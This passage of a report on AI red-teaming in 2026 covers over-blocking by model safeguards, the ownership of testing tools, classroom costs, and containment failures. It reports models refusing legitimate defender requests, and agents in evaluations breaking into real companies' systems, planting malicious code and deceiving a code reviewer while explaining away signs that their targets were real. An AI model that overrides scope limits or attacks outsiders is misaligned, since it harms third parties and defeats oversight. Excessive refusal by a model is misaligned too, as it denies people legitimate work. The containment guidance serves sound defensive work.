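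The failures exposed a weakness in the design, though a forum thread can't show how common they were. OpenAI treated each new check as a fresh decision, so people who had lost access through the company's mistake had to qualify again, and support staff could not correct the outcome. A user in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* had run into the same obstacle in July, after losing approval because of a change to a paid plan. Under the ordinary rules, users who no longer have a qualifying hardware key can also lose approval and must then repeat the identity check, according to OpenAI's help page.

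The loss was less severe than the June block because these users kept their ordinary accounts and could still use models with the standard safeguards. But one person got an error message when trying to open old chats made with the Daybreak model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Researchers who use such a service would benefit from keeping separate copies of the logs.

### Complaints about over-blocking

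Other users kept their access but found that safeguards blocked harmless work. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, users of its coding tool filed more than 30 complaints about this in April. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* lists blocked requests involving cybersecurity teaching materials, structural biology and even prompts in Russian. Some users complained that the filters blocked security work that Anthropic had already exempted. Thirty complaints is a tiny number for such a popular product, but most people who get a refusal probably rephrase the request or give up without complaining.

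The code editor Cursor independently confirmed the problem in its reply to a customer in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*. It said that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than its predecessor and was producing many false alarms on legitimate code. Cursor advised the customer to switch to another model, which was easy because the editor offers models from several companies.

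Anthropic defended most of this blocking as deliberate. Its classifiers stop some requests that are probably harmless, because a filter that blocked only clearly harmful requests would miss harmful ones that look innocent. The company calls the extra blocking a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If a hypothetical filter lowered its threshold for blocking from a 50% chance of harm to a 5% chance, it would catch more attackers, but nearly all the additional people it stopped near the 5% threshold would be innocent.

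Anthropic did apologise for one set of limits, the hidden restrictions on requests about developing frontier AI models that Fable 5 launched with. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, whereas it could release invisible ones quickly with few false positives. It called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restrictions visible, but warned that false positives might increase as it refined them. These limits didn't concern cybersecurity, but hidden restrictions are a particular problem for red teamers, who can't tell whether a poor answer means that the model lacks the ability or that a safeguard has interfered.

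OpenAI mostly answered complaints by giving approved users more permissive models. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that security partners had told the company its earlier GPT models sometimes refused requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI responded in April with a model that refused less. In August it released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders, at a time when many defenders were still reporting high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The more permissive models helped people who could pass the checks. The August failure came nine days after GPT-5.6-Cyber's release.

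The best measurement of over-blocking uses older models. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to models during a US competition in which college teams defend live computer networks against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The study counted vague advice as a refusal.

| Students' requests | Refused |
|---|---|
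| All requests | 12.2% |
| Without / with attack-related words such as "exploit" | 11.2% / 30.5% |
| Without / with a claim of authorisation | 11.6% / 21.8% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Strengthening a system against attack | 43.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent. Downloading a model therefore doesn't remove any refusals the developer trained into it, but the user can try to train them out.

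Models refused students who said they had permission more often than those who didn't. Students may have mentioned permission when asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claims and resubmitted the same tasks. Refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent, which suggests that the claim itself often caused the refusal. Such refusals are understandable, since real attackers often make the same claim falsely. The paper also reports a 50 per cent refusal rate for requests with both a claim of permission and attack-related words, but the other percentages imply that only about ten requests had both, so that figure is very uncertain.

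The models in the study never refused to analyse logs, but Hugging Face later found such requests blocked. Hugging Face's logs contained live exploit code, and Anthropic's newer models have separate classifiers that can stop a request even if the model would have answered it. The study is therefore good evidence that safeguards can misclassify defenders as attackers, but it does not show how often they did so in 2026.

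### Backup models and the case for safeguards

Supporters of open models think these events show that safeguards harm the wrong people. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh of Reuters that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. Records of real attacks partly support his argument, since some Cairn attackers used GLM, the same model family that let Hugging Face continue its investigation.

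But the harm a refusal does is much easier to see than its benefit. Hugging Face could describe the hours in which commercial models wouldn't help, but criminals who give up after a refusal rarely tell anyone. Campbell and colleagues tested only honest requests, so their study can't show how many attackers the same safeguards would have stopped. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that AI companies should rethink who gets which capabilities instead of simply removing the guardrails. That seems the better response to the July case, though it would have done little in June, when vetted partners lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, or in August, when the vetting system failed.

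Defenders can arrange a backup before this argument is settled. A second commercial model is of limited help because it may fail when the first does. If two models each refuse one urgent request in ten, both will refuse only one in a hundred if their refusals are unrelated, but may both refuse nearly one in ten if they react to the same exploit code. An order from one government can also affect both at once. A downloaded model is more likely to work when the hosted ones don't, because it has different weaknesses, such as poorer performance or the need for more memory than the defender has. A defender who downloads GLM-5.2 adds practically nothing to the risk of misuse, because attackers can already get it. A company's need for a backup doesn't settle the harder question of whether developers should keep releasing stronger open-weight models.

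For someone learning to red team, losing access to a model is usually an inconvenience. A student who uses PyRIT can switch to another target, although a student whose target, attacker and judge all come from one vendor will lose all three together. Losing access is a bigger problem for a study of a particular model. Someone halfway through testing Fable 5 on 12 June could neither finish nor substitute another model. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a different classifier, so results from before and after the block weren't directly comparable.

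Over-blocking can also distort an exercise's results. If a vendor makes its filters stricter, the attack success rate falls and the model looks safer, even if it now refuses ordinary requests too. An environment can detect this by sending harmless requests alongside the attacks and reporting the refusal rates for both. The students' requests from the defence competition would be a good starting point because they are realistic and all of them should have been answered.

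## Who owns and pays for the shared testing tools

Learners who switch to open tools so that no vendor can cut them off still depend on whoever maintains those tools. Two open tools changed hands in 2026. OpenAI bought Promptfoo, a startup whose program tests models from any developer, while Anthropic gave its own tool, Petri, to a nonprofit.

### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo sends attacks to a chatbot or agent, has a model judge the replies, and reports which attacks worked. Ian Webster wrote the first version on nights and weekends while leading an AI engineering team at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. He and Michael D'Angelo turned it into a company in 2024 and raised about $23.4 million from investors.

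OpenAI (2026) announced its purchase of Promptfoo on 9 March and didn't disclose a price. Promptfoo had only 23 employees, but Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, 130,000 were using it each month, and teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on it. Promptfoo's website also listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

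The founders promised that Promptfoo would stay open source and keep supporting models from many developers, and OpenAI pledged to keep the existing licence. OpenAI also planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. Neither announcement gave an outside body the power to enforce the promises. TinyFish's *OpenAI Buys Promptfoo*, a critical comment in a company newsletter, noted that OpenAI had announced no formal separation between the open project and the commercial product.

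So far OpenAI seems to have kept its word. When Agent Security Index checked on 9 November, Promptfoo still had its permissive MIT licence, its latest release was two weeks old, and someone had changed the code that day. The instructions still explain how to use a Claude model as the judge. In June, OpenAI (2026) began winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended Promptfoo to Evals users, which gives it more reason to maintain the tool. One small sign of neglect is that in July, Promptfoo's *Release Notes*, a monthly summary of new features, still ended with January 2026.

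The free version's main restriction, a limit of 10,000 probes a month, is older than the purchase. A probe is one request to the target. Promptfoo's *Open Source Limits* already listed the limit in September 2025, and it was the same a year later. A user who exceeds it can't start a new scan until the first of the next month. Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference* states that the limit applies even if the user runs all the models on her own computer.

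The default judge doesn't seem to have changed either. TinyFish reported that it was OpenAI's GPT-5 at the time of the purchase, and Promptfoo's *About the Grader* still listed GPT-5 in May 2026. Promptfoo chose that default when it was a startup with no model of its own, presumably because GPT-5 judged well. Now that OpenAI owns Promptfoo, someone who compares Claude, Gemini and GPT with the default settings is letting one competitor's model grade all three in that competitor's own tool. There is no evidence that GPT-5 favours OpenAI's models. Still, anyone comparing vendors should replace the judge, which takes a few lines in a settings file, or use judges from two developers and read the cases where they disagree.

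The purchase had a bigger effect on who receives the data. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* explains that, by default, a user who hasn't supplied an OpenAI key or signed in with ChatGPT sends Promptfoo's servers a description of her application, the test prompts, the target's replies and her email address. If she supplies an OpenAI key, the processing goes through her OpenAI account instead, and a ChatGPT login can do the same. All three routes lead to OpenAI or a company it owns. A Google engineer who tests an unreleased product with the default settings would therefore send the results to a competitor's subsidiary.

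Users can avoid most of this by choosing another developer's model or a local one, but some attack generators run only on Promptfoo's servers. These include some of the most useful generators for a learner, such as those for indirect prompt injection, bias and many kinds of harmful content. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists complete data isolation only in a paid plan for companies that host everything themselves.

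### Anthropic's transfer of Petri

Petri tests for bad behaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving or flattering users or going along with harmful requests. One model, the auditor, invents a situation and talks to the model being tested, and a second model judges the transcript. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AISI has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research.

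Anthropic also used Petri to compare its own models with its rivals', so it had a stake in the results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), published in January, included results for recent models from across the industry.

In May, Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that people across the industry would see the tool's results as neutral and credible. Anthropic compared the move to its donation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, to the Linux Foundation. Users now get Petri from Meridian's code repository. *Automated alignment evaluations have a place* quotes the tool's documentation, which describes Petri as a collaboration between Meridian and the UK AISI's Red Team.

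| | Promptfoo after the purchase | Petri after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the code | OpenAI, under an MIT licence | Meridian Labs, as open source |
| Who sets the roadmap | OpenAI, which also builds the technology into Frontier | Meridian Labs, with the UK AISI |
| Which model judges | GPT-5, unless the user replaces it | The model the user sets |
| Who receives test data | Promptfoo or OpenAI, unless the user changes the settings | The vendors of the auditor, target and judge models, if these are hosted |

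The transfer removed the most obvious conflict of interest, since Anthropic can no longer decide alone what Petri tests or how it scores the answers. Anthropic probably gave up little, because it can still use the tool and its good results are now easier to believe. But its influence on the content will take longer to fade. Petri came out of Anthropic's own fellowship programme, and version 2.0 alone added 70 scenarios. An Anthropic model also still runs and scores the test if a user chooses Claude as both auditor and judge. Version 3.0, released with the transfer, makes the auditor and the target separate components, so users can change one without the other.

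Anthropic's announcement doesn't say who will pay for the work. If Meridian came to rely on donations from AI developers, it would also have a conflict of interest, though a milder one than a developer has when testing its own models.

### What an open licence secures

The MIT licence allows anyone to copy, change and sell Promptfoo's code, provided they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI could publish later versions on stricter terms, but it can't take back the versions people already have, so a rival or a group of users could continue developing the last open one. This possibility may protect users better than OpenAI's promises do, because OpenAI would lose much of what it bought if it drove them away.

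A copy would still be worse than the original. It would lack the attack generators that run on Promptfoo's servers, which, according to Promptfoo's own documentation, produce significantly better attacks than local models do. The 23 employees went to OpenAI, and the 248 people who had contributed code might not move to a copy. Users would also have to decide whether to trust its new maintainers, especially if several groups started rival copies.

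Inspect Evals is an open-source library of more than 90 ready-made tests for the UK AISI's Inspect framework. The British and American government testing centres both use it. But Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, a funding request from autumn 2025, describes a serious shortage of staff. The maintainers, a team at Arcadia Impact, asked the UK AISI to increase their funding from 1.5 full-time posts to 3, but received funding for 1.2 because of budget constraints and a new tax requirement.

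That gave them about two-thirds of the engineering time they needed to answer most bug reports and code contributions by their own deadlines. The work is hard to postpone because the tests rely on other people's software. When one Hugging Face library moved to a new major version, some tests stopped working. Others had errors but didn't crash, so users had to check them before relying on the results. The team asked for $50,000 to cover three months, and individual grant-makers provided it. Two of them wrote that a larger funder should take over.

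Only a few people may also be responsible for publishing new versions. PyPI, the site from which most Python programmers install software, lists 15 projects under the account of one developer, JJ Allaire, including Inspect, Inspect Evals and two of Petri's add-ons. Other people write much of the code and may be able to publish it too, but one person's departure could slow work on several of the most important open tools at once.

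### Who pays for the other tools

Microsoft pays its own staff to develop PyRIT and RAMPART. It uses the tools to test its products and sells a hosted agent built on PyRIT, so the funding is fairly stable, but it lasts only as long as the tools are useful to Microsoft.

Microsoft also funds outside researchers. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, from July 2026, announced the External Red Team Alliance, which made unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. Microsoft said it didn't want to steer the research towards its products. A second part of the programme will recruit specialists in particular languages, regions and kinds of attack to work with Microsoft's red team.

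Microsoft didn't publish the amounts, but *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reported the same sum. If every lab got this much, the programme cost $450,000. At the rates in the Inspect Evals request, $25,000 would pay for one software engineer for less than three months. The gifts can support a study or part of a student's work, but they are too small to pay for maintaining a major tool. They have no conditions, so Microsoft has little direct influence over the results, although a lab that hopes for a second gift may prefer not to embarrass the company.

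Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the 2024 public exercise with NIST, earns part of its funding by designing and running evaluations. It built a web application for its events in which participants can write prompts and flag bad replies on the same screen. Humane Intelligence's *Insights* lists a December 2025 announcement that it would release the application under an open licence. It is working on the release with Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and has hired the software company SolDevelo to help. In February 2026 Humane Intelligence still described the release as a plan. The finished application could be valuable for classes, because most open red-teaming tools assume that the user can program, and people who can't have already used this one. Google's support means that a company with its own models is helping to pay for a tool that may test them.

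Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, is instead developing a project called asago jointly with other organisations. The project is meant to turn a company's written AI policies into tests, run them with existing red-teaming tools and suggest fixes. Red Hat wrote that "the best outcome for AI safety is one that no single company controls". Its partners include Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM Research, the browser company Brave, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities.

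Sharing the work among rivals makes it harder for any one of them to skew the tool in its own favour. But asago is at an early stage, and Red Hat has described the project's partners and design in more detail than how decisions are made. Users can already try the part of asago that reads policies, as well as midojo, a separate open framework for testing agents against indirect prompt injection. Midojo is more relevant to learners, since asago is mainly for companies that need to approve an agent and keep records for auditors.

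Government funding avoids the conflict of interest that comes with selling models. The UK AISI has kept Inspect current, with a release on 7 November 2026 and support for OpenAI's GPT-6 models. But the staff shortage at Inspect Evals shows that a government can support a framework well while paying too little for the tests that make it useful. Arcadia's work for the institute between January and September 2025 was worth only about £110,000.

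### Purchases by security companies

Companies besides OpenAI are also buying in this market. Agent Security Index lists six commercial red-teaming platforms, and larger companies have bought or agreed to buy three of them. The network-security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and Anaconda, which distributes software for data scientists, announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026. The third is Dreadnode, which created the practice platform Crucible.

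CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 3 November that it had signed an agreement to buy Dreadnode. Press reports relayed by The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) gave the price as about $95 million. CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase in the quarter ending 31 January 2027, and had not done so when Agent Security Index checked on 9 November. CrowdStrike plans to build Dreadnode's tests, which cover more than 100 attack strategies, into Falcon, its paid security platform. After the purchase, it could keep Crucible as a source of recruits and attack data, much as Gray Swan uses its Arena, or drop it as a distraction.

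These buyers have different incentives from OpenAI's. A developer that owns a testing tool might want its own models to do well, while a company that sells protection benefits if the tests find many weaknesses in everyone's models. The second bias is a bigger problem for customers, who may pay for protection against unlikely attacks, than for learners, who mostly want to know whether an attack works and can check that themselves.

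The purchases may also make prices harder to compare. Of the six platforms, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. Its basic plan is free, and the next two plans cost $149 and $1,499 a month.

### What a class of 30 would pay

The tools are free, so the largest costs of practice are usually the model and the teacher's time. The estimate here uses assumed prices, which a teacher should replace with the vendor's current ones.

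Suppose 30 learners each make 300 attempts in a month, for a total of 9,000. On each attempt, the target reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500, then a judge model reads 3,000 and writes 200. A mid-range hosted model costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

The target would read 18 million tokens and write 4.5 million, which would cost $36 + $45 = $81. The judge would read 27 million and write 1.8 million, for $54 + $18 = $72. The total would be $153, or about $5 per learner. Agents cost more because they call the model repeatedly. If an agent makes ten such calls on each attempt, the target would cost $810 and the total would be $882, or about $29 per learner.

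If the learners already have laptops that can run a local model, they pay only for electricity, which costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The estimate assumes that each laptop uses 60 watts and takes a minute for every call to the target or judge. Alternatively, the school could buy a $4,000 workstation that uses 400 watts and takes ten seconds per call.

| Set-up | Chatbot exercises, per class | Agent exercises, per class |
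|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | $153 | $882 |
| Learners' own laptops | About $4 | About $20 |
| Shared workstation, first class | $4,004 | $4,022 |
| Shared workstation, each later class | $4 | $22 |

On these assumptions, the workstation would pay for itself in the 27th class if learners attacked only chatbots, but in the fifth if they attacked agents. The laptops are by far the cheapest option, but they are slow, and each learner's 300 attempts would take 10 hours for the chatbot exercises or 55 hours for the agent ones. If the workstation handled one call at a time, it would need 50 hours for the whole class's chatbot exercises or 275 hours for the agent ones, so 30 people couldn't comfortably share it during a lesson unless it processed several calls at once.

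The hosted figures depend heavily on the choice of model. If the class used a leading model that cost five times as much, the chatbot exercises would cost $765. Many models also reason at length before they answer, and vendors usually charge for that text. If the target wrote 3,000 tokens per attempt instead of 500, the original $153 would rise to $378. Respan, a software vendor, estimates that Promptfoo's users typically spend $50 to $500 a month on hosting and model calls. The $153 estimate for chatbot exercises falls within that range, and the estimate for agents is well above it.

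A class that shares one Promptfoo account could also run out of free probes. The 9,000 single-message attempts fit within the monthly limit of 10,000, but five-message conversations would require 45,000 probes. The limit also applies to local models. The teacher could use PyRIT instead, or give each learner a separate account. The MIT licence would also let her remove the limit from her own copy of the code, although few teachers are likely to try.

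The teacher's time may well cost more than the computing. Twenty hours of building exercises and fixing installations, at $50 an hour, would add $1,000 to either option. A hosted arena would save most of this time and charge the learners nothing, as long as they are old enough to join and its exercises suit the course. A class with a small budget could practice mostly on laptops and use a hosted model for the last 30 of each learner's 300 attempts. Even with agents, that would add only about $88 for the whole class.

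## Test environments that failed to contain AI agents

In 2026, AI agents attacked the systems of uninvolved people and companies during security exercises run by the UK AISI, OpenAI and the testing company Irregular. These operators know far more about containment than a typical teacher or volunteer. The agents were playing the attacker and could run commands on a computer. The operators had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure what the models could do without them.

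### The UK AISI's open connection

In July the UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges (simulated networks built for practice attacks). According to the institute's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the person reviewing changes to it. The reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

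The agents broke no technical barrier, because the institute had left internet access on so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its virtual machines protected its own systems from the agents but not anyone else's. The only other safeguard was the prompt, which, according to OpenAI (2026), listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't tell them how they could use the open internet. The software developer Willison was most surprised that the institute had no network sandboxing. The institute already used finer network controls in its other evaluations, so it knew how to prevent this.

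Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3 per cent). Faulty prompts in some runs implied that the agent couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, which probably encouraged it to look elsewhere. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

The activity began on 25 July, and the institute contained it within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July. The alert came from general monitoring of traffic leaving the network, because the institute had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute also worked with GitHub, the code-sharing site, to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users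 they had contacted.

### Irregular's mistaken connection

Irregular tests models for AI developers before release. A misconfiguration left some of its exercises connected to the internet, although Anthropic and OpenAI both understood that the exercises had no internet access and the models had been told the same in their instructions. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the company had invented a name for the target of one exercise without noticing that it matched a little-known real domain. Some models found the real site and broke into it.

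Semafor reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also modified an outside company's systems, according to OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) gives the most detailed account. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Four affected the company with the matching name, where Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, including one at a security company, whose credentials it then took. The sixth run compromised a third company's web application. A sealed network would have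 prevented all six break-ins, not only the four that a better choice of name would have prevented.

The earliest incidents happened in April, so they went unnoticed for about three months. By the time Anthropic published, it had made contact with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Irregular attributes the public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using ambiguous language to make several compromises sound like one, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Anthropic's account supports him, and Irregular hasn't published the total number of compromises.

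Irregular said that such incidents happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's rate was six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. These rates are low, but test companies run many simulations. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, an operator who ran 10,000 simulations would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one incident. Incidents are also hard to spot in the logs, because a hacking exercise is full of activity that ordinary security software would flag as an attack.

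### Models that carried on

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from 31 August, still blamed operational security, but also identified two faults in the models' behaviour. The models explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

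The three Claude models in Anthropic's July account reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but continued, Mythos 5 concluded again that it was in a simulation, and an unreleased research model stopped. Three cases are too few to show that newer models are safer.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the UK AISI's test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other developers' models gave similar results. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent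 of them, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. An operator therefore can't assume that a new model will respect a boundary because the last one did. AISI (2026) concluded in October that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

OpenAI had a technical barrier, but its agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) notes that OpenAI first saw forbidden internet access in late May but didn't connect it to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July.

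### Expert hosts and people at home

Hosted environments can fail to contain agents even when experts run them, but the hosts can still respond usefully. After containment failed, the UK AISI stopped every related run at once, Anthropic searched months of old transcripts, and both contacted the people affected. Outsiders also depend on a host's willingness to disclose failures. According to Willison (2026), Google knew in July that its Gemini model had broken into real companies' systems during testing, but didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal asked. Google's reason was that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company.

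The full number of incidents is uncertain. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In about half, the actions reached an outside party. He estimates that the full number is probably more than 80.

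A volunteer who runs a powerful agent at home has no security team watching her network traffic, and probably won't read hundreds of turns of logs. If the agent attacks a stranger's website overnight, she may never find out. She can't count on a complaint to alert her, because the victims in Anthropic's tests were companies with production systems, and at least two of them didn't notice. If she does find out, there is no obvious authority for her to notify, and she may not know how to reach the victim.

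Home users are less likely to have such capable agents. The UK AISI and Irregular were testing models with reduced safeguards, which the public can't get in that form, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what Claude did. But open-weight models have no such safeguards running on a vendor's servers, and they are becoming more capable, so the risk at home will probably grow even if the exercises stay the same.

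Most beginner exercises don't carry this risk. The agent that sorts the sock advertisement can only label messages, so it can't contact anybody even if it misbehaves. The risk is also absent when a program sends one model's attacks to a chatbot the learner has chosen, because neither model can open a web page or run a command.

Simulated tools can support fairly advanced work. In August, Anthropic described tests in which a second model made up the result of every command. The model under test, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that rewarded cheating, broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated infrastructure belonging to other companies. A practice environment could use the same method to teach learners how agents misbehave, but it would be less suitable for practising against real software, because the second model may invent results that a real system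 wouldn't give.

The danger starts when an agent has both a way to act, such as a command line or a browser, and a working internet connection. Some exercises in indirect prompt injection give agents both. If a learner gives her agent a real browser and email account, a planted instruction could make it email a real person.

### Measures that would have helped

Network isolation is the most important measure. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run hacking evaluations without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model's API, with the key stored outside the sandbox. The testers also have to check this configuration before every evaluation, which would probably have exposed Irregular's mistake. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends enforcing network rules outside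 the agent's machine, so that an agent that takes over the machine can't change them. It also advises treating local stores of software packages as part of the security boundary. OpenAI's agents escaped through the program that gave them access to such packages, as SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains.

A learner with a local model can disconnect her laptop from the internet. If she uses a commercial model, the laptop needs a connection but the sandbox doesn't, as long as the software keeps the model outside the sandbox, as Inspect does.

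Irregular now intends to check fictional domain names before each run, because people register new domains all the time. Beginners can more easily use names with endings such as ".test" and ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register a public site under them. These names make an exercise look less realistic, which matters to someone measuring a frontier model but hardly matters to someone learning the basics.

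Credentials in the sandbox should be fake unless the exercise requires real ones. If an agent leaks a fake password, the operator loses nothing and may learn of the leak when somebody tries the password. Each run should also start in a fresh environment. Agents in the UK AISI's test reused accounts that earlier agents had left on the public internet, and OpenAI's isolation first failed between sandboxes that shared an environment.

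An environment also needs a way to stop an agent quickly. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model appears to be trying to escape or has unexpectedly obtained internet access. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study based on the Hugging Face incident, found that monitoring can shorten an intrusion but doesn't remove the agent's access. Its figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the finding is consistent with the UK AISI's experience, in which agents had already contacted strangers by the time monitoring raised an alarm.

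Clear instructions take almost no effort to write. Anthropic asks testers to state which targets and actions are allowed, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". In Irregular's tests, the claim that the models had no internet access was false, and it gave them a reason to treat real sites as simulated. Testers should also confirm that the agent can solve the exercise within the rules. Work by Järviniemi and colleagues suggests that instructions won't reliably stop a capable model, so they are useful only in addition to isolation.

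*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that controlling more capable agents remains unsolved. The first point is more relevant to practice environments, since few of them need the most capable agents.

### Guidance published so far

In its August account, Irregular promised an open white paper on how to run such evaluations safely, and OpenAI said it would take part. The paper does not seem to have appeared by early December. OpenAI also announced a review of its arrangements with outside testers and said it planned to bring together developers, evaluators and national institutes.

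The closest thing to a shared standard is a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents in "super intelligence" training and evaluation, published on 16 October by the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. According to the summary in The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should allow connections only to listed addresses through a monitored gateway, discard infrastructure after one use, and plant "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent leaves its intended area. After an incident, they should shut down the agents involved, preserve the logs, and notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including third parties that weren't the final target. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA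 issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should check that the monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents.

This advice is sensible, but it is written for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and a teacher is unlikely to have independent auditors. The guidance also covers only "uninstructed" actions, and it counts anything an agent does because of a prompt injection as instructed. If a learner planted an email that caused an agent to write to a real customer, the guidance would not cover this, although the effect on the customer would be the same. People who run injection exercises therefore need a broader rule, such as reporting any contact with a real outside system.

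### Defaults for open software

Open software can include many of these measures from the start, and a learner who knows nothing about containment would get them automatically.

| Measure | What the software can do by default | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Start the sandbox offline, test for a connection and refuse to run if it finds one | Justify and list any address the agent needs |
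| Fictional targets | Use reserved domain endings in every supplied exercise | Check any names she adds |
| Throwaway credentials | Generate fake ones for each run and keep the API key outside the sandbox | Keep real accounts out of the exercise |
| Fresh environments | Delete the sandbox after each run, but keep the logs elsewhere | Remove anything the agent left outside |
| Stop conditions | Limit time and number of actions, and end the run if the agent tries to reach an unlisted address | Respond to alerts |
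| Clear scope | Add standard instructions on permitted targets and actions | Describe the limits of her own exercises |
| Incident reporting | Save the configuration with the logs and supply a report form | Contact the people affected |

Saving the configuration is useful even when nothing appears to go wrong. SC Media's commentary proposes saving it for every evaluation, so that if someone finds a fault months later, the operator can tell which runs it affected. A software project could then announce a faulty version, and its users could check their records.

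Because the code is open, a user can change any of these defaults, which seriously limits their protection against someone who wants to attack a real target. But the operators in these incidents didn't want their agents to attack outsiders, and defaults are well suited to preventing such accidents. Defaults should also be easy to relax a little. If the only choices are no internet and unrestricted internet, a user who needs one download will choose unrestricted internet, much as the UK AISI did. A list of permitted addresses lets her allow the one she needs without opening access to the rest.

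The connection test would have caught an open path like the one at Irregular, but not the one at OpenAI, which the agents could use only after exploiting an unknown flaw. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the boundary together with the model, and Anthropic asks its partners to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real evaluation. That is too much to expect of beginners, but the maintainers of an open environment could do it for each major version and publish which models they had tried.

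Incident reporting is the hardest measure to automate because somebody has to read each report, warn other users and fix the fault. The Inspect Evals team was already struggling to keep up with ordinary bug reports.

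## Ways to limit misuse while keeping practice open

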